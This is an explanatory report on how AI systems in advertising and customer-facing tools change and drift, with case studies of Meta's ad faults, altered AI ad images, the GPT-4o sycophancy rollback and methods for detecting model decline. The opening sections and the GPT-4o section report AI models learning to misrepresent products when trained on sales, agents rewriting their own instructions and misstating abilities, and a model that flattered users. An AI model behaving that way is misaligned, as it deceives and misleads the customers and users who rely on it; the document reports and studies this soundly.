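A second set of experiments gives the claim better support. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated customers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personalities. Misrepresentation rose for both models under both methods. For Llama trained on winners and comments, it rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, but Qwen's increases were small compared with the variation between checks. Results for election messages and social media posts were less consistent. With the original audience, for example, Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training.

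El and Zou tested whether the gains in persuasion carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its result with simulated customers. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real people might discourage false claims. A bidding or writing system that learned from returns as well as sales would get some of that feedback. They also trained each model on a single batch of data, so the study doesn't show whether deception builds up over repeated retraining.

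The closest independent follow-up appears to be *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which supports the general claim but doesn't rerun El and Zou's sales experiment. It also found that training a model only to persuade could produce misaligned behaviour without any instruction to misbehave, and that safeguards reduced it. Other simulations have shown similar behaviour. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among AI agents bargaining over prices. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes work by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions, began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

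Slanted descriptions may be a bigger problem than outright lies. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) studied AI models that steered people towards sponsored books. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others, but the gap for fabricated claims was only three points. They also added more warnings to their descriptions of the other books. A check for false statements would miss most of this.

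For a shop, the practical risk depends on what its generator learns from. The evidence means that sales results alone can't show that Google's advertisements are honest, however often the system learns from those results. It doesn't show that the advertisements are deceptive because Google runs the text it expects to perform best.

### Meta's overspending in April 2023

Retraining helps even less when the software around the model breaks. On Sunday 23 April 2023, from about 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. US Eastern time, Meta's advertising system spent heavily for advertisers whose campaigns are normally quiet then. AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reported that most of the overspending was on Facebook and Meta's Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps.

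The way advertisers set their limits made this worse. According to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*, many set a very high daily budget so that a sudden rush of customers doesn't stop the campaign, and rely on a cost cap, such as $20.80 per conversion, to keep normal spending far below that budget. When the cost caps failed, only the daily budget limited spending. One advertiser with a $50,000 daily budget, who usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m. with no recorded conversions.

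Advertisers and their agencies reported the problem, mostly on Twitter. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base*, one buyer reached three Meta representatives over the next few days, and two seemed to be hearing about the problem for the first time. Meta updated its public status page and had its sales staff contact some advertisers, but by Wednesday it had not put a notice in its advertising dashboard. AdExchanger thought thousands of advertisers had probably lost money without knowing it, because a dentist or a cheese shop may not check its account every week.

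Meta at first said only that it had fixed a technical issue. It later told Gizmodo (*Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*) that the issue had caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns aimed at certain sales goals, which made them spend faster. Its sales staff told advertisers that part of the cause was a tool that optimises campaigns across websites and apps. Meta had been promoting that tool by email and in its advertising dashboard.

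Some advertisers said Meta had charged them more than double their daily limit. Meta said it had no evidence of spending beyond the 25% over a daily budget that its rules allow. The $60,000 case fits Meta's statement because it was only 20% over the $50,000 budget, but it was at least 20 times what that advertiser usually spent. Meta's statement could therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the harm.

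Meta promised to follow its normal refund process, and advertisers expected to get only part of their money back. In its statements that week, Meta didn't say why the cost caps had failed, how many advertisers it had overcharged or how much they had lost. AdExchanger's estimates ranged from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The complaints of 2024

On 14 February 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of the marketing agency 1-800-D2C, found that Advantage+ had spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets in under two hours. The price of a thousand ad views had risen from less than $28 to about $250, The Verge reported, and the ads had brought in almost no revenue. Williams said the system then repeatedly overspent for weeks and exceeded his cost caps. His agency stopped using Advantage+ in early April.

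According to Williams, Meta admitted to a bug on 14 February and apologised, but never told him what had happened. Meta took almost a month to refund the agency. Another business owner said Meta's representatives knew of no fault. In April a spokesperson said Meta had fixed "a few technical issues" with its advertising platforms and that the system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers. The public record of the incident is limited. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists it as *Meta's AI Ad Platform Reportedly Causes Overspending and Poor Performance*, but the entry's only source is The Verge's article.

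More complaints followed in September 2024, when six media buyers described their problems in Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’*. Ashvin Melwani of the supplement brand Obvi said that a campaign that normally spent about $280 an hour had spent $6,000 in one hour that spring. Another buyer, David Herrmann, estimated that a fault in June had cost his clients $300,000 to $400,000, though Marketing Brew could not verify the figure. Meta's status page listed at least a dozen disruptions to its advertising tools since late May, four of them major.

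Meta replied that bugs are a normal part of software development, that it fixes them quickly, and that it had reduced the number of disruptions from the year before. Both accounts could be true, because fewer faults overall can still cause serious losses for the advertisers they affect. Six unhappy buyers also can't show how common the problem is.

### Telling a fault from drift

Exceeding a cost cap doesn't prove that the software is broken. In the earlier bidding example, drift doubled the cost of a sale, and new data fixed the problem.

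The overspending of April 2023 was clearly a fault. It began in the middle of the night, hit many unrelated businesses at once and ended about six hours later, and Meta called it a technical issue. Retraining could not have limited the damage, because in Google's example a bidding system takes about two days to adjust to a change. Unless Meta removed that night's results from its records, its models may later have learned from them.

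The longer complaints of 2024 are harder to classify. One agency told The Verge that some clients were paying three or four times as much for ad views as a year earlier. A fault could have caused part of that increase, but ad prices were rising on other platforms too. More competition for the same space would be a change in the market, which a refund or software fix would not reverse.

An advertiser that mistakes a fault for drift may keep losing money while it waits for the system to relearn. The opposite mistake is to pause the campaign whenever results dip, which gives up sales and may restart the learning phase.

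Harry Delmege of the agency MHI Media had to make this choice in August 2024. Meta's tools had been showing a fashion brand's advertisements mainly to younger people on Instagram, then switched to people over 65 on Facebook. Few of them bought anything, and Delmege estimated the client's loss in the high five figures. The cause could have been a bug, a deliberate change by Meta, or a model that had learned a misleading pattern from its data. Delmege could have seen the damage in sales by age group, but only Meta had the records needed to find the cause. When he spoke to Marketing Brew, he still didn't know whether the switch was intentional.

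## Who can check a system that its supplier keeps changing?

Companies that rent AI models are often in Harry Delmege's position. They know what the output should look like but not what the supplier has changed.

### How a system changes while its user does nothing

What a language model writes depends on more than the model. In simplified form:

output = f(customer's message, model version, hidden instructions, settings, serving software)

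The hidden instructions are text that comes before every message and sets how the model should behave. The serving software is the code that runs the model on the supplier's computers. A shop may write some of the instructions and choose some of the settings, but the supplier can change everything else that happens after a customer sends a message.

A supplier can release a new model version under an existing name, as with gemini-flash-latest. When the supplier retires a model, the shop has to move its prompts to one it has never tested them on.

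A chatbot's hidden instructions can change within minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had altered the bot's instructions without authorisation, and began publishing them so that outsiders could see later changes.

Faults in the software that runs a model can also make its answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different use, affecting 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. The model's name and version had not changed, and Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline that users were reporting.

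On advertising platforms, the change is often a new feature that is on by default. In November 2025, advertisers complained on Reddit and X about a banner in their Meta dashboards saying Meta had turned on an enhancement for their active ads, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Some said the change didn't appear in the campaign history, which normally lists every edit they make. Meta had not commented. If these advertisers were right, anyone who dismissed the banner would have had no record to explain any change in their results that week.

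### True Classic's grandmother

The best-known dispute over such features involves True Classic, an American menswear brand that usually aims its advertisements at men aged 30 to 45. Business Insider reported the case in October 2025, and *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises it. Bryan Cano, the brand's head of marketing, said Meta had replaced his best-performing advertisement, which showed a young man in a matching fleece set, with an AI-generated picture of a cheerful grandmother in an armchair. The new advertisement ran for several days before customers told the company about it.

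Meta replied that advertisers who use its full image generation feature can review the pictures before their advertisement runs. Cano said he had no chance to preview this one. Both statements could be true if Meta was describing advertisers who ask for a picture and inspect it, while Cano's picture was made after his advertisement had launched. But Drecksler's summary doesn't establish when Meta made the picture or which setting allowed it.

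Previews catch some mistakes. Lectric, which sells electric bikes, found that Meta had made an advertisement showing a car flying through clouds, and stopped it before it ran.

True Classic's president, Ben Yahalom, told AdExchanger that the brand spent most of its Meta budget on automated Advantage+ shopping campaigns, and that advertisers should ask whether the control they want improves performance. A company that is happy to let Meta choose its audience can still object when Meta changes the advertisement itself.

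### The complaints of 2026

In early 2026, customers of Snag, a British tights brand, complained about advertisements with an artificial sheen and unusually thin models. Snag says it never uses generative AI. *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers* (Parisi, 2026) reports that Meta had used AI to make the pictures from Snag's own advertisements. Brie Read, Snag's founder, said that some of the pictures made larger models thinner or replaced Black models with white women, and that one showed a woman with three legs.

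Read said that Meta had altered about 5% of the ads even though Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could. In Marketing Brew's *Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative*, a Meta spokesperson said that the company tests AI versions on a small share of ad views and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings. Snag may have missed that setting among the many others, but some advertisers in the PiunikaWeb report said they had used it and still received the new enhancement.

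The 5% figure helps explain why customers noticed first. If Meta alters the advertisement in one view in 20, at random, an employee who looks at it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing only the approved version. Over a million views, customers would see an altered version about 50,000 times.

In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a bicycle with a second pair of handlebars sticking out of the saddle. The bicycle's maker, Van Rysel, had supplied a real photograph, but REI said that Meta had automatically enrolled the retailer in a personalisation tool that altered it. PPC Land (2026) reported that the advertisement ran for about a week and that social media users spotted the fault several days before REI took the advertisement down. The Interline, a fashion technology publication, thinks it very likely that nobody at REI or Van Rysel saw the altered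 picture before it appeared, because Meta's software generated it on the fly.

Business Insider returned to the subject in July. All eight advertisers and agency executives it interviewed said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine. According to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*, Meta responded that its terms make advertisers responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. That rule is reasonable when advertisers have asked for a picture and can inspect it, but it gives little protection when they don't know the picture exists.

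### Did the settings turn themselves back on?

Many advertisers also say that they switched AI features off and later found them on. Rok Hladnik's agency, Flat Circle, manages about $100 million a year in Meta advertising. Drecksler notes that he told Business Insider his staff set aside several mornings a week for checking for this. EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* reports that another executive said the problem had affected most of their 15 clients on Meta. One agency's Meta representative offered to check the agency's ads by hand before a big launch, which suggests that Meta took the complaint seriously.

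Some of these cases may have other explanations. The advertising agency JumpFly points out in *Meta's Advantage+ Settings* that Advantage+ is a collection of tools with controls at several levels, so switching one off can leave others running. Meta also changed how companies that manage advertisements through their own software opt out. Meta's *Standard Enhancements for Advantage+ Creative* explains that one choice used to cover a bundle of changes. Advertisers now choose separately for each feature, and a single-image advertisement has four, including image touch-ups and text changes.

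Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing said that advertisements built before a feature existed could later have it switched on. To the advertiser, this looks like a setting that has reversed itself, although nobody had ever set it. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) reports that Edge Marketing now disables most of these features.

Copying an advertisement can cause similar trouble. Marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen found that Meta could take discount offers from a shop's website and show them in a copied advertisement, even if the shop had turned promotions off in the original. In November, *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the setting controlling this was in Commerce Manager, a separate tool from the advertisement editor. These offers are at least genuine, but a shop may not want to give 20% off to people who were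 about to pay full price.

In March 2026, Meta began carrying an advertiser's opt-out over to later campaigns, which should remove one common cause of the problem. The change would not have helped a company like REI, which said it didn't know about the tool and so had no reason to opt out. Agencies were still complaining in July and August, though some of their examples may have dated from before March.

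It isn't clear how common this is. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an official Meta and TikTok partner that represents many beauty brands, told Parisi that she hadn't seen other AI-generated ads run without the advertiser's consent. Reporters look for unhappy advertisers, and Meta declined to discuss the examples with Marketing Brew on the record. But REI and Snag publicly described changes they hadn't approved, so the risk is real even if most accounts never have the problem.

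### Approving words that will soon be replaced

Google's machine-written advertisements pose the problem even when every setting works as described. With a refresh every 48 hours, a 90-day campaign goes through about 45 of them. A refresh may not change anything, but suppose each has a 1% chance of introducing a sentence the shop would reject. The chance of at least one such sentence during the campaign is:

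1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%

A careful review on the first day can't lower that figure. The reviewer could ask to approve every refresh, but somebody would then have to read new text every two days.

The number of variations also makes checking difficult. Meta can make up to 150 variations of an advertisement, and advertisers can't preview them all, according to an earlier article on PPC Land. A shop with 20 advertisements could have 3,000 variations, which would take nearly 17 hours to read once at 20 seconds each.

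The shop has more control over what goes into the system. Google's text draws on the shop's web pages, as Rijo notes, so an accurate returns page makes an accurate advertisement about returns more likely. But a colleague who edits a product page may also change an advertisement without knowing it. Since August 2025, Meta has let advertisers list words that its generated text must avoid, but PPC Land found no documented way to lock part of a picture, such as a bicycle's frame.

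### The 2023 ChatGPT study

When the language model behind a customer chat changes, it can also be hard to tell whether it has become worse. A 2023 study is still a useful example, although the models it tested are long out of date.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first release of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

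Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the text from running as a program, but the original researchers hadn't tested whether the code inside the marks was correct. Every number in the first maths test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The guess had changed, but neither version seemed able to tell whether a number was prime.

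Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to the test, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The formatting criticism was therefore right about the code, but it doesn't explain every change in the study.

For a business, a model's formatting could matter as much as its ability. Suppose a shop's software copies a model's product descriptions straight onto its website. If an update makes the model start each description with "Here is your description!", that line will appear on every product page, even if the descriptions themselves have improved. The shop needs to test the whole path from the model to the web page, and to record separately whether each description was correct and whether the software could use it.

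### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a failed update, shows how a change can pass its launch checks and still be a mistake. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thinks the new signal weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. The training rewarded what pleased the audience, as it did with the sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment.

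The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for excessive agreement. It released the update despite these concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed the hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small changes and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

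After the update, a company whose staff used ChatGPT to draft replies to angry customers would have had a more agreeable assistant for several days without being told. The update would not have reached a shop whose software used a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o.

### What the user can do

Fixed versions are therefore the simplest defence where the supplier offers them. They stop a planned model update from arriving unannounced, but answers can still get worse when the serving software fails, as happened with Claude in 2025. They also don't last, because suppliers retire old models. Meta doesn't offer advertisers fixed versions of Andromeda, its matching system, so they can't choose to stay on last year's version.

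A standing set of test prompts lets the user check each new version against the old one. A shop might keep 200 real customer questions with personal details removed, along with the facts a good answer must contain. It runs all 200 before and after every change. In this invented example, the shop's score falls from 97% to 92%:

| | Passes after the update | Fails after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 180 | 14 |
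| Failed before | 4 | 2 |

Only the 18 questions whose result changed show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen only about 3% of the time. The shop therefore has good reason to delay the switch. It should also read the 14 failures, because a wrong answer about allergies may matter more than all the others if those are just clumsily worded.

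The same model can give different answers to the same question, so the shop should first run the set of test questions twice on the old version to see how much the results vary without an update. A bigger limitation is that the set covers only problems somebody thought of. OpenAI had far more tests than any shop, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. Adding a question after every complaint helps, as does having somebody who knows the customers read a few full conversations.

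Users can run the tests when a supplier gives notice of a change. Google gives two weeks' notice before it switches the model behind its "latest" names, which is enough time to run 200 prompts but may not be enough to fix the problems they reveal. When Meta changed how software controls its creative features in January 2025, it gave developers at least 90 days to upgrade (Meta, 2025). After that, requests in the old format could fail, or Meta could treat them as requests in the newest one. An automatic upgrade could be worse than a failed request if the software appears to work but now does something different.

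Frequent notices would be hard to keep up with. The title of Jon Loomer Digital's *83 Changes to Meta Advertising in 2025* implies a change every four or five days, and most small shops have nobody to read about them all. Notices also cover only what the supplier knows about and thinks worth mentioning. OpenAI didn't think the GPT-4o update was worth mentioning. Nobody can give advance notice of a fault.

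A large customer might ask for a contract that includes a minimum notice period, the right to stay on an old version while it tests the new one, and a record of every change to its account. David Halter of the advertising group Dentsu told Gray that advertisers need to know what Meta is changing, to be able to protect essential parts of an advertisement, and to be confident that what they approved is what appears. A big agency may be able to negotiate for these protections, but a shop that spends £500 a week accepts the standard terms, and Meta's standard terms make the customer responsible for checking.

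Rollback limits the damage only once somebody has found a problem, and it can't undo what customers have already seen. Ori Gold's agency, Bench Media, pauses the advertisement, disables the enhancement, restores the approved picture or text, and checks what is running after it republishes, because a setting that came back once may do so again. If a shop looks at its live advertisements once a week, a bad one will run for three and a half days on average before anybody there notices. That is roughly how long one ran at True Classic, which had no such check.

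### The case for frequent updates

Suppliers can fairly reply that a system that never changes keeps its faults. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was also a change made without asking users, and few of them would have wanted to wait 90 days for it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found improvements between March and June 2023. GPT-3.5 became much better at the prime number test, and GPT-4 directly answered fewer dangerous questions.

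Meta told Marketing Brew that its changes to Andromeda in the third quarter of 2025 improved "ads quality" on Facebook by 14%. Meta chose the metric and measured it itself, so this is weak evidence that any particular advertiser gained. But Meta could hardly wait for each of the millions of businesses that use this matching system to approve every improvement.

Even the disputed creative tools sometimes help. Edge Marketing tested an online shop's advertisement against a version with an AI-generated background and the same product and text. Over a month, the AI version led to five purchases and the original led to none. Harangi was right not to draw a broad conclusion, because twice as much was spent on the AI version. If both were equally effective per dollar, each purchase would have a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI version, and all five would come from it about 13% of the time.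 Still, she chose the change, limited it to the background and kept the original running for comparison.

A shop that refuses updates and stays on one model until its supplier withdraws it will have to accept a year's changes at once, possibly in a hurry. If it tested each new version as it came out, it would have fewer differences to examine each time and could stay on the old version a little longer whenever the new one failed.

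## Can decline be detected before the sales results arrive?

A shop can mark 200 test answers in an afternoon because it already knows what a good answer contains, but it can't yet judge today's bids or customer scores because some of today's visitors will take weeks to decide whether to buy. Researchers have tried to correct for late sales, to watch the incoming data for changes, and to estimate a model's accuracy with few or no results. Several of these methods work well in tests, but most depend on assumptions that only the real results can confirm.

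### How late the sales are

Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, showed that delayed outcomes are a problem for advertising models because a purchase can come up to a month after the advertisement, and until then the customer looks like somebody who isn't going to buy. Gigli and Stella (2024) note that a purchase eventually appears in the records, but customers don't report that they have decided against one.

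Chapelle used data from Criteo, an advertising company. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues calculated in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) that 30% of the conversions in those data came within an hour of the click, but half took more than a day and 13% took more than two weeks. In a newer Criteo dataset, from 2020, 58.7% of conversions came within a day of the click, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on predicting conversions, includes private data from two companies with much shorter delays. The longest recorded delay was 22 hours at one company and 18 hours at the other.

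Suppose that 40% of a shop's eventual sales arrive on the day of the click (all the shop's figures in this section are invented). If 1,000 clicks will lead to 20 sales, the shop has recorded only eight of them by the end of the first day:

recorded rate = true rate × share of sales that have arrived = 2% × 0.4 = 0.8%

With the earlier target of $40 per sale, a bidding model that used the 0.8% without correcting it would bid $0.32 instead of $0.80 and lose auctions it should have won.

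The shop could wait until nearly all the sales are in, but then its model would learn from old data. Yasui and colleagues found that labelling about 90% of the Criteo conversions correctly would mean waiting at least two weeks. They also cite Chapelle's finding that 11.3% of the traffic came from new campaigns, which older records don't cover.

### How a delay model corrects the figures

If the shop knows that 40% of sales arrive on the first day, it can divide 0.8% by 0.4 and recover the true 2%. Chapelle's model makes a similar correction for each click. One part estimates the chance p that the click will ever lead to a sale, and another estimates how long the sale would take. For a click that hasn't yet led to a sale:

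chance that it still will = p × s ÷ (1 − p + p × s)

Here s is the share of sales that take longer than the time since the click. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, so in this example 40% of the outstanding sales arrive each day. After one day s is 0.6, and a click without a sale still has a 1.2% chance of leading to one. After a week s is about 0.03 and the chance is below 0.1%. The model can treat the week-old click as a failure while leaving the day-old click undecided.

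Yasui and colleagues at the Japanese company CyberAgent reached the same goal by changing how much each record counts in training. In the example, a sale had a 40% chance of arriving by the end of the first day, so each of the eight recorded sales counts as 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 sales. The other 992 clicks each count as slightly less than one failure, because 12 of them will lead to sales later. The weighted totals are 20 sales and 980 failures, which match the true result. To learn these weights, the researchers pretended that their records had stopped at an earlier date, such as a week ago, and checked which sales had arrived since.

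They then tested the method on a live campaign for 14 days, randomly choosing the corrected or uncorrected model for each bid. Over about a million advertisement views, the corrected model brought in 31% more conversions and spent 28% more, so each conversion cost about the same. This is good evidence that the uncorrected model had been bidding too little. But this campaign counted conversions for a week after the click, and in historical data from two campaigns that counted them for only one or three days, the improvement was not statistically significant.

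### When the correction fails

The exponential curve fits the Criteo data badly. If half of all sales took more than a day, a single exponential curve would put only about 3% of them in the first hour and almost none after two weeks, compared with the actual 30% and 13%. Chapelle's model helps by letting the expected delay vary between clicks, but Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, found that another type of curve looked closer to the observed delays. When they simulated delays of that type, the error in Chapelle's model did not disappear as more data came in.

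Chapelle's model also did poorly when delays were long and conversions rare. The lowest average conversion rate they simulated was 10%, five times the shop's. On the real Criteo data, they found that the model often failed to settle on an answer during the first two weeks, when it had few known conversions to learn from. But when Yasui and colleagues trained it on three weeks of data, it predicted conversions more accurately than a model that ignored the delay.

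Safari and colleagues list further assumptions, including that a sale is never reversed, which fits poorly with a clothes shop that offers free returns. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting net conversions.

The most important assumption for detecting decline is that the true conversion rate stays fixed. The delays must also follow their usual pattern. In a Google paper, *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, Badanidiyuru, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) note that this pattern differs between advertisers and can change over time. The table shows the recorded conversion rate for one day's clicks if customers buy less, or if they buy as much as before but take longer.

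| | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern: 2% buy | 0.80% | 1.57% | 1.94% |
| Half as many buy, at the usual speed | 0.40% | 0.78% | 0.97% |
| 2% buy, but only 20% of the outstanding sales arrive each day | 0.40% | 0.98% | 1.58% |

After one day the last two rows are identical. In both cases the delay model divides 0.40% by 0.4 and estimates a true rate of 1%, so the system halves its bid. That is right if customers are buying less, but wrong if they are only taking longer to decide. After a week the rows differ, but with 1,000 clicks the difference is about 10 sales against 16, which chance could easily hide. With 10,000 clicks, the difference would be clear, at 97 sales against 158.

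A sales promotion can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose an offer that ends tonight makes customers hurry, so that 60% of sales arrive on the first day. A true conversion rate of 2% then first appears as 1.2%. The correction turns this into 3%, the bid rises to $1.20, and each sale costs $60 instead of $40. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that existing corrections often assume a stable delay pattern.

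Other early signals can help. Yang and Zhan, in *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model with Post-Click Information in Recommender Systems*, found that what people do after a click helps predict whether they will buy, so a shop could watch how many visitors put something in their basket. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendations, describes related methods that learn how short-term signals correspond to long-term results. But that relation can change too. If the shop raises its delivery charge, just as many people may fill their baskets but fewer may buy.

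### What a drift alarm measures

A drift alarm doesn't wait for sales at all. It compares today's visitors with a reference sample, often using the population stability index, or PSI. The shop sorts visitors into groups, works out each group's share in both samples, and adds up:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The index is zero when the shares are identical and rises as they move apart. A customary alarm level is 0.25. In the earlier two-group example, the input shift cut group A's share of visitors from 80% to 40%:

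PSI = (0.4 − 0.8) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + (0.6 − 0.2) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72

In the concept drift, the shares stayed the same and group A's members bought half as often.

| | Shares of A / B | PSI | Alarm at 0.25? | Cost per sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 80 / 20 | – | – | £20 |
| Input shift | 40 / 60 | 0.72 | Yes | £20 |
| Concept drift | 80 / 20 | 0 | No | Nearly £38 |

The alarm goes off for the change that didn't affect the cost of a sale but misses the one that nearly doubled it. A different threshold wouldn't help, because harmful and harmless changes can both give a reading of zero.

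The index also depends on how the shop defines its groups. If the shop puts the first AI shopping agents in a group of their own, that group's old share is zero and the formula divides by zero. Shops usually avoid this by adding a small number to empty groups, but the index then depends partly on the number they chose.

Two-sample tests instead estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the two samples. This protects a small shop from reacting to an odd day. With large samples, though, the tests flag almost any change. If group A's share moves from 80% to 80.2% between two samples of a million visitors each, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,500 comparisons, yet the PSI is below 0.0001 and few marketers would care. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared detection methods on image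 data and found that two-sample tests generally worked best on the outputs of an already trained classifier.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) that engineers rely on drift measurements even though these correspond only weakly to losses in performance. Drift alarms are still useful for catching broken data. If the "country" field goes blank overnight, an alarm can reveal it the next morning, long before the sales results would.

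### Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

Some methods try to measure the harm directly from the model's predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 4% of the customers it scores at 4% buy. The shop can then forecast its sales by adding up the scores. It can estimate the accuracy of a calibrated churn model in the same way. If the model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60%, it should get about 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200 right, or 75%.

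In the two-group example, this method correctly estimates the conversion rate after the input shift, when the average score falls to the true rate of 2.2%. It misses the concept drift. The inputs haven't changed, so the average score stays at 3.4% even though only 1.8% of visitors buy.

No method can reliably estimate a model's accuracy from customers' records and the model's scores alone. Suppose these are identical in two markets, but the model is right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. The method must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 90% would be 40 points too high for the second market, and even the safest estimate, 70%, would be off by 20 points in each. To do better, the method has to assume something about what has changed.

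Leest and colleagues illustrate the cost of assuming the wrong thing. They used data from a music streaming service to train a model that predicts which subscribers won't renew. Then they compared two ways of estimating its performance on new customers:

- **Reweighting** gives more weight to old customers who resemble the new ones. It assumes that people with the same recorded data still behave the same way.
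- **Matching** pairs new records with old ones and reuses the old outcomes. It assumes that the recorded data have changed but the customers' behaviour has not.

The researchers simulated a fall in listening and a software fault that replaced half of the customers' listening figures with zeros. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the customers who leave and wrongly flags fewer of those who stay.

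| What changed | Error with reweighting | Error with matching |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The fault set listening figures to zero | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost perfect for the real change, but under the fault it misclassified active listeners whose figures were missing as people who had stopped listening. Matching handled the fault but missed the higher risk of leaving among people who really did listen less. To choose between the methods, a company has to know which kind of change it has, and it can't tell from the customer data alone.

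### Counterfactual model testing

Leest and colleagues' solution is to look for that evidence in the software's own records. Those records may show that a database lookup failed, that a set of customer figures is a week old, or that a new version of a calculation has gone live. Counterfactual model testing then recreates the observed changes on old customers whose outcomes are already known, and measures how the model would have done:

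1. Take a sample of past customers with known outcomes.
2. Find faults in the new data by comparing the software's records from the two periods.
3. Recreate each fault in the old sample. If customers' ages are missing from 60% of new records, delete them from old records until the same share is missing, and fill the gaps the way the live system does.
4. Reweight the old customers to match the new audience, using only information that the faults haven't affected.
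5. Run the model on the altered sample and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

The weight in step 4 is each customer type's new share divided by its old share. In the two-group example, a past visitor from group A gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 and one from group B gets 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The estimated conversion rate is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 3 × 1% = 2.2%, which is correct.

To estimate the value of a repair, the company reruns the test with one fault removed and everything else unchanged. The difference between the two results is the expected gain.

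The method needs an old sample that includes every type of customer in the new audience. It also assumes that people who match on the information used to set the weights still have the same mix of other characteristics and the same outcomes as before. Concept drift breaks that assumption. If group A starts buying half as often, both weights stay at 1 and the estimate stays at 3.4%.

The researchers tested the method on 12 public datasets and on three cases with dated records (the streaming service, taxi trips and loan defaults). They tried three kinds of model and added six kinds of fault to real data in which the population had already changed. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate for the streaming service was from the model's actual accuracy.

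| Fault | Assume nothing changed | Reweighting | Matching | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Out-of-date values | 12.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Changed calculations | 13.5 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |

Reweighting alone produced most of the improvement over assuming no change, so a company without detailed software records could still get much of the benefit in a case like this. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of the F1 score than the full method did.

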